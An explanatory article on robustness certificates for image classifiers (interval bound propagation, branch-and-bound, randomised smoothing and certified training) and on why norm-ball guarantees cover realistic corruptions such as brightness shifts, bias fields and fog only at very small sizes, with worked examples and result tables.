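# Norm-ball robustness certificates and realistic image corruptions

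## What a norm-ball certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a proof that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image in a stated set around a given image. In most research the set is a norm ball, which contains all images within a fixed distance of the given one, measured in a chosen norm. The idea grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Cameras and scanners mostly degrade images in other ways. Fog, blur, a change of lighting or a shaking hand changes many pixels together. The result can look almost unchanged to a person but be far from the original in the norms that certificates use, so it may fall outside the set that the proof covers.

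### Images, distances and local robustness

A classifier takes an image as a vector, a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 grey values. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Researchers usually scale the values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 is eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The classifier f turns the vector x into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

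Most of the literature measures distance with the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference between corresponding pixels, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the difference. For example, a three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and an altered copy (0.53, 0.16, 0.80) differ by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, so their L-infinity distance is 0.04 and their L2 distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If all three pixels instead move by 0.04, the L-infinity distance is still 0.04, but the L2 distance rises to 0.04 × √3, or about 0.069. An L-infinity ball limits each pixel's change separately, while an L2 ball limits their combined change. With d pixel values, the L2 distance can be up to √d times the L-infinity distance, and for CIFAR-10 √d is about 55. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that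 a change with an L2 norm of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The property that a certificate establishes is local robustness. In the form that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give it, an image x with correct label y and a radius ε define the ball B = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}, and the network is locally robust at x if

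argmaxⱼ f(x′)ⱼ = y for every x′ in B.

Equivalently, the network is locally robust if the smallest margin in B is above zero, where the margin is the score of class y minus the highest score of any other class.

An attack searches B for a point with a negative margin, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an MNIST "eight" and an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls the image back into the ball when it leaves. After 200 steps from each of 10 starting points, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a "two".

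### Proof by propagating bounds

Finding the exact smallest margin is NP-hard, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on it. The certificate holds if the bound is positive, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the network may be robust and the bound too loose to show it.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the bounding method that needs the least computation. It encloses the possible values at each layer in a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. When a layer computes Wz + b, the midpoint μ of the box becomes Wμ + b and its half-width r becomes |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each limit separately. According to Gowal and colleagues, IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

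A very small network is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let two inputs x₁ and x₂ each vary between −1 and 1, and write s for their sum. Three hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(s + 1), h₂ = ReLU(s), h₃ = ReLU(s − 1),

and the output is the margin of the correct class, m = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + 0.5. IBP places s between −2 and 2, which gives h₁ the range [0, 3], h₂ the range [0, 2] and h₃ the range [0, 1]. The lowest margin that these ranges allow is 0 − 4 + 0 + 0.5 = −3.5, so IBP yields no certificate. The true minimum is 0.5. The error arises because IBP combines h₁ = 0, which requires s to be −1 or less, with h₂ = 2, which requires s to be 2. No input does both.

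Symbolic interval propagation keeps each bound as a linear expression in the inputs, which preserves some of these dependencies. In the example, h₂ is at most (s + 2)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve between −2 and 2, while h₁ is at least s + 1 and h₃ is at least 0. Together these give m ≥ (s + 1) − (s + 2) + 0.5 = −0.5. Because the terms in s cancel, the bound is now much closer to the true minimum of m, but it is still too low to give a certificate.

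Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem at a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. Where s ≥ 0, h₁ = s + 1, h₂ = s and h₃ ≥ s − 1, so m ≥ 0.5. Where s ≤ 0, h₂ and h₃ are zero and h₁ ≥ 0, so m is also at least 0.5. Both halves pass, so the certificate holds. This example needed only one split, but the number of splits can grow exponentially in a large network, so verifiers run with a time limit for each image.

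The leading tools combine these methods. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, which both run linear symbolic bounds on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. Soundness matters so much in this field that a correct result in that year's competition earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 100. The competition still runs annually on standard hardware, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

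### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the other family of certificates, does not use the network's internal structure. It takes any base classifier f and builds a new classifier g from it. To classify x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the class that f gives most often. The certificate applies to g, not to f.

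Suppose that f returns the winning class with probability at least pA under the noise, and every other class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g keeps its answer for every image within L2 distance

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are 0.842 and −1.282, and R is 0.25 × 2.124, or about 0.53. Many implementations estimate only pA and assume the worst about the rest, pB = 1 − pA. The formula then shortens to σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives 0.42 for the same image.

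The proof rests on the worst case among base classifiers that return class A with probability pA around x. With two classes, this is a classifier with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift δ. Around the shifted image x + δ, it returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For any longer shift, the same construction gives a base classifier with the same vote probabilities around x for which the answer of g changes. The vote probabilities alone therefore cannot certify any shift outside this L2 ball, whatever kind of image change produces it.

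In practice nobody knows pA exactly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a typical protocol for CIFAR-10, with 100 noisy copies to select the class and then 10,000 copies to compute a lower bound on pA, with a permitted error probability of 0.001. If the lower bound is under one half, the classifier abstains. The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the exact binomial lower bound on pA is about 0.9993, which gives a certified radius of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. On CIFAR-10 that L2 ball contains an L-infinity ball of radius about 0.014, or 3.7/255.

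Smoothing's strength is that it works with networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0 they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy dropped to 44% because the larger radius needs heavier noise. The procedure is slow. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with up to 100,000 samples each.

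### Certified training and current accuracies

Verifiers can prove little about networks that were not trained for verification. Adversarial training, the usual defence against attacks, adds attacked images to the training data. The resulting networks withstand attacks well, but their robustness is hard to prove. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) examined such a network on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The network withstood a standard set of attacks on 73% of test images, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 images, with up to 600 seconds for each. A low certified figure can therefore reflect the limits of the verifier as much as a weakness of the network.

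Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the training loss. In the method of Gowal and colleagues, IBP computes the lowest score that the correct class could receive and the highest score that each other class could receive, and the loss penalises the network when these worst-case scores favour a wrong class. The radius starts at zero and gradually increases, and the network adapts until the loose interval bounds become fairly tight for it. Surprisingly, tighter symbolic bounds tend to give worse training results, apparently because they make the loss harder to optimise. Most current methods use attacks to soften the IBP loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on attacked images, and SABR runs IBP only over a small box around an attacked image.

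The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained the main methods in one code base with systematic tuning and found that much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappeared. Kaulen and colleagues then searched each method's settings for the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced another method, AD-CERT, which trains the network to imitate the outputs of an adversarially trained one and uses an IBP loss to keep it verifiable. The table gives the configuration with the highest certified accuracy that each research group lists for ReLU networks. Each pair is ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy,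 in percent.

| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.52 / 94.00 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

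Networks trained for certification have lower ordinary accuracy. With standard training the same architecture reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10, about 12 points more than a network certified at 2/255 and nearly 40 more than one certified at 8/255. Progress at the larger radius has been slow. Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 32% there in 2018 (a verified error rate of 67.96%), and the best figure that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network built so that its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has stalled at larger radii.

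All of these numbers are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned settings on the test set in their main comparison. This is common practice in the field, and they followed it so that their results would be comparable. When they repeated the search with a separate validation set on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, every method did worse. Differences of a few tenths of a point between columns therefore mean little. The gain of almost three points on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, is more substantial.

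### Two uses of "white noise"

*Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) uses the term "white noise robustness" for robustness over any L2 or L-infinity bounded set around an image. The term is misleading because the definition involves no randomness. Each pixel may vary independently of the others, and the certificate must hold for the worst combination. The set also includes small uniform shifts of all pixels, but IBP cannot use the fact that the pixels move together.

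Randomised smoothing uses literal random noise that is far larger than the perturbations the certificate covers. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy lies at an L2 distance of about σ√d = 13.9 from the original, while the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 samples is 0.80. The base classifier must therefore label most copies correctly at a distance about 17 times larger than the worst-case guarantee. Random noise of a given length is much easier to withstand than the worst perturbation of that length, so the two senses of the term should be kept separate.

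### Benchmarks for realistic corruptions

Research on corruptions grew up with different tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
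- weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" introduced ImageNet-C along with CIFAR-10-C, a version for CIFAR-10. The corrupted images are meant for testing models, not training them.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations", which introduced ImageNet-C, defines corruption robustness as the expected accuracy of a classifier f on c(x), where x is an image and c is a corruption drawn according to roughly how often it occurs in the world. The paper contrasts this with adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small perturbation for that particular classifier. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore evidence about a sample of corrupted images. It gives no guarantee for a fog pattern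 outside the sample, and it does not involve a norm or a radius.

The main score, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors on each type of corruption by those of AlexNet, an early image network, and averages the results over the 15 types. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100. Most of that improvement came from better accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much accuracy each network lost under corruption and found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

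Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, did the same for handwritten digits, again with 15 corruptions, including rotation, shear and spatter. They chose varied corruptions that leave the digit recognisable, and did not search for the worst case. Several published defences against adversarial examples made networks less accurate on MNIST-C. This was an early sign that making a network more robust in a small ball can make it less robust to corruption, though Mao and colleagues think certified training has some potential to help on shifted data.

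### Three questions behind "transfer"

The question of whether a certificate "transfers" to realistic corruptions can mean any of three things. Let T(x) be the corrupted version of a clean image x, and R(x) the certified radius around x.

1. Does T(x) lie inside the ball certified around x? This is a matter of measuring ‖T(x) − x‖ and comparing it with R(x), and it does not require running the network on the corrupted image. If the distance is smaller, the label is certain to stay the same. If it is larger, the certificate gives no information either way.
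2. Does the network classify T(x) correctly? Only a test can settle this, and a benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C supplies one. A network may do well on images far outside every certified ball, as a smoothed classifier's base network does on its own noise.
3. How large is R(T(x)), the certificate around the corrupted image? Such a certificate protects a foggy photograph against further small changes, for instance by an attacker. It offers no protection against the fog.

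If a corrupted image T(x) lies at distance D from the clean image x, and D is less than the certified radius R(x), then T(x) keeps the certified label. It also has a certificate of radius at least R(x) − D, because the ball of that radius around T(x) lies entirely inside the certified ball around x. The converse does not hold, because a classifier can have high accuracy on corrupted images, or large certificates around them, even when those images lie outside the balls around the clean ones.

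Accuracy and certificate size can also rank training methods differently. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports both for smoothed classifiers on MNIST-C at σ = 0.25. It measures certificate size by average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. On the brightness corruption, the Stability training method had higher accuracy than MACER (98.1% against 97.1%), but MACER had a slightly larger ACR (0.606 against 0.599). Neither metric measures how far the brightened digits lie from the originals.

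## A uniform brightness shift measured against the certified ball

The simplest structured perturbation adds the same number β to every pixel, giving x′ = x + β, which lightens or darkens the whole image. It is a crude model of a change in exposure. Because it has only one parameter, the distance from x to x′ is easy to calculate in either norm and compare with the radii that certified networks reach.

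### What an L-infinity certificate covers

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network gives the same answer throughout the L-infinity ball of radius ε around x. The proof covers every image in which no pixel value changes by more than ε, regardless of how the changes to different pixels are related. This includes images produced by a uniform shift with |β| ≤ ε, or by a gentle left-to-right gradient of light or a thin haze that changes no pixel by more than ε. Clipping doesn't affect this, because a pixel that the shift would push past pure white stops at 1 and so changes by less than β.

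An L-infinity certificate therefore covers smooth changes as fully as grainy ones, despite the name "white-noise perturbation". It fails to cover a change of lighting only when the change is too large.

The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy after any alteration that moves each image by at most ε, provided no image's true label changes within that distance. (The ℓₚ norms include L2 and L-infinity.) A network with a certified accuracy of 65% on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 will therefore classify at least 65% of those images correctly after any brightness shift of up to 2/255, even if the shift differs from image to image.

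In practice the network receives only the image the camera delivered, which may already be too bright. The argument still holds because distance is symmetric. If a verifier certifies the delivered image at radius ε, and the undistorted image lies within ε of it, the network gives both the same label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against reading more into such a certificate, which does not show that the label is right or that the image is undistorted. If a lighting change larger than ε has already pushed the image into the wrong class, a verifier can certify the wrong label for that image.

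### The size of the shortfall

Lighting changes often multiply pixel values, so a pixel of value v becomes (1 + c)v. With c = 0.1, a pixel of value 0.6 moves by 0.06, or about 15/255, which exceeds both of the usual CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 and 8/255. For the same pixel, a certificate at 8/255 covers brightening of up to about 5%, and one at 2/255 covers up to about 1.3%. These percentages are lower for brighter pixels, because the same c moves them further.

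In the L2 norm the shortfall is larger, because every pixel adds to the total. A uniform shift of β has length |β|√d, so a certified radius R covers shifts of up to R/√d. No change limited to |β| per pixel is longer. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) use the standard inequalities to convert a guarantee in one norm into a guarantee in another, and they point out that the converted guarantee becomes weak when d is large.

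*A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, by Sun, Mehra and colleagues, reports an average certified radius of 0.461 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.600 on clean ImageNet images for smoothed networks with standard Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55, the average radius covers a brightness shift of 0.0083, or about 2/255. ImageNet images at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours have d = 150,528 and √d of about 388, so the average radius covers a shift of 0.0015, or about 0.4/255, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file. The best training variants tested reach average radii of 0.535 on CIFAR-10 and 0.751 on ImageNet, enough for shifts of about 2.5/255 and 0.5/255.

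| Certificate | Largest uniform shift covered | As a share of a pixel value of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity radius 0.3 | 76/255 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity radius 2/255 | 2/255 | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, L-infinity radius 1/255 | 1/255 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, average L2 radius 0.461 | 2.1/255 | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, average L2 radius 0.600 | 0.4/255 | 0.3% |

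MNIST is an exception. Its digits are almost pure black and white, so different classes lie far apart, and networks reach a certified accuracy of about 94% at a radius that covers even large brightness changes. MNIST results are therefore misleading about how well norm-ball certificates cover lighting changes in photographs.

The average radii count misclassified images as zero, so they understate the radii for correctly classified images. Correcting for this does not close the gap between certified and realistic brightness shifts. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius that can be certified with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies is 0.80, which covers a shift of only 3.7/255. On ImageNet, the radius of 3.0 that Cohen and colleagues certified for 12% of images covers only 2/255.

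Because of its higher resolution, an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same visible shift is seven times as long in L2. The average certified radius is only 30% larger on ImageNet, although the networks there used twice as much noise. Cullen and colleagues argue more generally that a user learns little from a bare radius such as 2, since all the images in one dataset might lie within that distance of each other, while no two images in another dataset might.

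Combining norms does not help with brightness either. Croce and Hein trained networks to be provably robust in both the L-infinity norm and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), and derived guarantees for every norm in between. An L1 ball of radius ε₁ contains uniform shifts only up to ε₁/d. Even the largest region they consider, the convex hull of the two balls, contains no larger uniform shift than the L-infinity ball alone.

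*Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a gradual 10–20% variation in intensity across the image as a common artefact in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Radiologists call this a bias field, and it comes partly from uneven radio-frequency coils. Henriksen and Lomuscio model it with a low-order polynomial. If the field only darkens the image, a pixel of value 0.6 loses between 15/255 and 31/255 where the effect is strongest. If it brightens one side and darkens the other, each by half that amount, the same pixel moves by between 8/255 and 15/255. In the second case, a certificate at 8/255 would just cover the mildest fields for mid-grey tissue, but not for a white pixel, which would move by 13/255.

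### Why the radius cannot simply grow

A larger ball would cover the shift, but it would also cover every other image at the same distance. In L2, a faint change to every pixel can be as large as a drastic change to a few. A shift of 15/255 on an ImageNet picture has an L2 norm of 22.8, which is enough to change a 26 × 26 patch by half the full range in all three colours.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives an example that starts from an ImageNet test photograph labelled "tennis ball". One altered version is at an L2 distance of 24.3 and looks almost the same as the original. Another is slightly closer, at 23.2, but the tennis ball is gone and a strawberry is the main object left. If the photograph has the usual 224 × 224 pixels, an L2 ball large enough to include a uniform shift of 16/255 contains both versions. A network certified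 on that L2 ball must also classify the strawberry version as "tennis ball". The original photograph shows both objects, which makes the example less clean but does not affect the distances.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes two general ways a classifier can err. It can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the content has not changed, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the content has changed. As long as every image in the ball has the same true label, training for robustness in the ball reduces excess sensitivity without making the classifier too invariant. If the ball also contains images with a different true label, a certificate guarantees that the classifier is too invariant.

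The L-infinity ball is less prone to this because it limits the change to each pixel separately, but low-contrast features can still disappear within it. In a medical scan, a lesion that differs from the surrounding tissue by less than 15/255 could vanish within a ball of that radius, and a certificate would then require the network to make the same prediction with or without the lesion. At radius 0.5, no classifier can have certificates for two different classes, because an image with every pixel at 0.5 lies in the ball around every possible image.

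Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion by considering human perception in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Among images at a fixed distance from an original, some take people a long time to tell apart from it and others are obviously different, so raising ε "does not provide a solution". They also tested a leading MNIST defence trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.3. Their attack altered the background freely but left each digit's strokes and the adjacent pixels unchanged. The digits stayed legible, but the network misclassified all of them. A ball large enough to include the attacked images would also have included images of other digits.

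Training for radii far below these limits already reduces accuracy. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, moving from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by about 25 points and certified accuracy by about 29, and a 10% change of brightness needs a radius nearly twice as large as 8/255. With smoothing, a larger radius requires more noise. The largest certifiable radius with 10,000 copies is about 3.2σ, so covering a shift of 15/255 would require a σ of about 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and about 7 on ImageNet. The ImageNet noise would be about seven times as large as the whole range from black to white and would obscure nearly all of a photograph.

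Mangal and colleagues dispute that the loss of accuracy is inevitable. They show that if images of different classes always lie at least 2ε apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate, is robust at radius ε, and takes little compute to certify because its outputs change slowly as the input changes. They consider this separation realistic for ordinary datasets. If they are right, part of the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and might shrink. But they prove only that such a classifier exists, and no published method comes close to finding one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The separation condition also applies only to images in the data, so it does not rule out an altered photograph like the one with the missing tennis ball, which belongs to no dataset but still lies inside the ε-ball.

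### A test on medical images

A verifier can certify brightness shifts without certifying the whole ball. The shifts with |β| ≤ b form a line segment through x, which the verifier can check directly by treating β as the only variable. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam compare the two kinds of check and conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than L-infinity noise and are harder to verify. This would contradict the containment argument if it held for perturbations of equal size.

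They used two collections of 28 × 28 medical images, PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays in two classes) and DermaMNIST (photographs of skin lesions in seven classes). They trained a small fully connected network and a small convolutional one on each, without adversarial or certified training. Test accuracy was about 83% on the X-rays and about 70% on the skin lesions. For each combination of network and perturbation, they took 20 correctly classified images and ran two verifiers on each, α,β-CROWN and Marabou. Marabou writes the network as a set of piecewise-linear constraints and searches for an input that changes the predicted label. Each of the 640 runs ended with a proof of robustness, a counterexample or no decision.

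Their main example is the convolutional network for X-rays, for which the verifiers found 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and only one under L-infinity noise. But the brightness shifts were larger, with limits of 5/255 and 10/255, compared with L-infinity radii of 1/255 and 3/255. Nineteen of the 23 came from the 10/255 setting, which is more than three times the larger radius. For the fully connected X-ray network, an L-infinity radius of 3/255 and a brightness limit of 5/255 each gave 34 proofs and 6 counterexamples.

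Only DermaMNIST has a comparison at equal size, with both perturbations limited to 5/255. Each row below covers 40 runs, from 20 images and two verifiers.

| Network and perturbation | Proved robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, L-infinity ball | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Fully connected, brightness shift | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Convolutional, L-infinity ball | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Convolutional, brightness shift | 8 | 21 | 11 |

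DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam note that brightness shifts are a subset of the ball of equal size. Any shift that changes the label is therefore also a counterexample in the ball, so brightness cannot truly cause more failures than the full ball on the same images. Yet the table lists more counterexamples for brightness with both networks. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of result, where a network appears more robust against a strictly stronger opponent, "hardness inversion", and they treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

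Undecided runs probably explain the result for the convolutional network, since the verifiers failed to settle 22 of the 40 L-infinity runs. If both rows used the same images, at least seven of those 22 must have counterexamples that the verifiers missed, because 21 brightness runs found one and only 14 L-infinity runs did. Unsurprisingly, a search over one variable finds failures more easily than a search over hundreds of separate pixels. The brightness check was also easier to settle, with half as many undecided runs and twice as many proofs, contrary to the general claim about difficulty.

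The one-run difference for the fully connected network is harder to explain, because no run was undecided. It could arise if the two settings used different images, which the study doesn't rule out, or it could be an error in the records. The two verifiers reportedly agreed on every case that both decided. If both decided all 20 images and agreed, the totals would be even, but they are 33 and 7. The overall totals are also inconsistent. The main results give 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 undecided runs, while the comparison of the two verifiers adds up to 406, 160 and 74.

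The study shows that moderate brightness shifts can make small networks with ordinary training misclassify images, but not that a brightness shift is worse than L-infinity noise of the same size. At 10/255, about 4% of the full range, neither verifier could prove the convolutional DermaMNIST network robust on any image, and 26 of 40 runs found a counterexample. Training had included random brightness changes of up to about 8%, which evidently did not protect against the worst shift in a smaller range. A proof for a ball of 3/255 or 5/255 would not have covered the shifts that caused these failures. With 20 images per setting, the exact rates are uncertain, as DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam acknowledge.

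### The case for norm balls

Researchers who defend norm-ball certificates mostly accept that the balls leave out realistic changes, but reply that nobody proposed them as a model of nature. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, whose 2015 paper made norm-bounded adversarial examples popular, intended them as a toy problem. Images close to a labeled image should share its label, so researchers can evaluate a network on them without asking a person to label each one. They hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems. This account has some authority because Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 critique with Gilmer.

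*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but defends it as a useful exercise. A model that fails in the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic threats, though robustness in the ball does not imply robustness to them. Mangal and colleagues likewise describe norm-ball robustness as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. They add that a verifier needs a precise set of images, and that nobody can write down the set of all images that mean the same thing to a person. A second network could judge similarity instead, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

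The argument from a minimal requirement is sound for an attacker who controls the pixels, because someone who can make large changes can also make small ones and will pick whichever works. It is much weaker for fog or a change of exposure, which are not chosen to make the network fail. A network may misclassify some contrived image in the 5/255 ball and still classify correctly under every brightness shift of that size. A norm-ball certificate is therefore sufficient for robustness to natural corruptions that stay within the certified ball, but it is not necessary.

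Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the argument holds even for attackers. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. A person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They also note that any defence that raises the ordinary error rate helps an attacker who submits unaltered images until one is misclassified. This objection applies to large radii, since the CIFAR-10 networks that Mao and colleagues certified at 8/255 misclassify about 46% of clean test images.

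Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on part of this and recorded the disagreement in the paper. He thought the right balance depends on how often attackers appear. For one defence, he cited an evaluation in which the defended network was the better choice only if attackers used the specified attack at least 7.1% of the time. The same reasoning applies to corruptions. A hospital whose scanner produces uneven images every day has more reason to protect against bias fields than against a rare attacker.

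Mangal and colleagues also claim that norm-ball methods underlie other kinds of certificate. The set of all rotations of an image is not a norm ball in pixel space, but the angle of rotation lies in an interval, which is a one-dimensional ball. β also lies in an interval. Bounding methods developed for balls of pixels can therefore work on a ball of parameters, if the network's input is rewritten as a function of those parameters. On this view, norm-ball methods remain useful even where a ball of pixels is the wrong set to certify.

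The two groups read the evidence differently on whether training a network for the ball also helps it handle corruptions outside the ball. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best solutions to the norm-ball problem did not seem to generalise to other threats. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues cited experiments in which such solutions did generalise.

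## Networks smoothed with Gaussian noise, tested on corrupted images

Randomised smoothing is a good test of whether training for a norm ball helps outside it, because the base network trains on noise far larger than the certified ball. Sun, Mehra and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2022. They computed the certified radii of smoothed networks around corrupted images. These radii cover further small changes to an image that is already corrupted, but not the corruption itself. They stayed fairly large on noisy CIFAR-10 images and shrank sharply on foggy and low-contrast ones.

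### Design and main results

Sun, Mehra and colleagues compared three training methods that add Gaussian noise to the training images. Gaussian augmentation does only this, SmoothAdv also trains the network to withstand attacks on the smoothed classifier, and MACER also adds a loss term that rewards large certified radii. The noise had σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet. Certification used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This raises the largest certifiable radius from about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 on CIFAR-10. Because certification with this many copies is slow, they certified 500 CIFAR-10 images and 350 ImageNet images for each corruption and severity.

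They sorted the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C by frequency. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. The grouping is rough, because they made it by comparing the corruptions' spectra by eye:

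- high frequency: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression
- middle frequency: defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur, elastic distortion
- low frequency: brightness, fog, frost, snow, contrast

The table gives the average certified radius (ACR) for each group, averaged over the five severities. The group figures for SmoothAdv and MACER are averages of the results for individual corruptions.

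| Dataset and training | Clean | High | Middle | Low | Loss, clean to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.427 | 0.325 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.436 | 0.344 | 36% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 | 74% |

Networks trained with SmoothAdv and MACER have larger certified radii than those trained with Gaussian augmentation in every corruption group, but their radii shrink by about the same proportion under low-frequency corruptions. At the highest severity, the reduction on CIFAR-10 reaches 54%. Radii shrink much more on ImageNet, falling by 36% even under high-frequency corruptions.

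The clean ImageNet figure is low for this kind of network. Another research group obtained an ACR of 0.733 for Gaussian augmentation with the same noise level and number of samples. A likely reason is that Sun, Mehra and colleagues left out the layer that normalises the input. They say this lowers ACR somewhat on clean images and raises it somewhat on corrupted ones. If so, a standard network would have a higher ACR on clean images and lose more of it on corrupted ones, so leaving out the layer probably doesn't exaggerate the loss.

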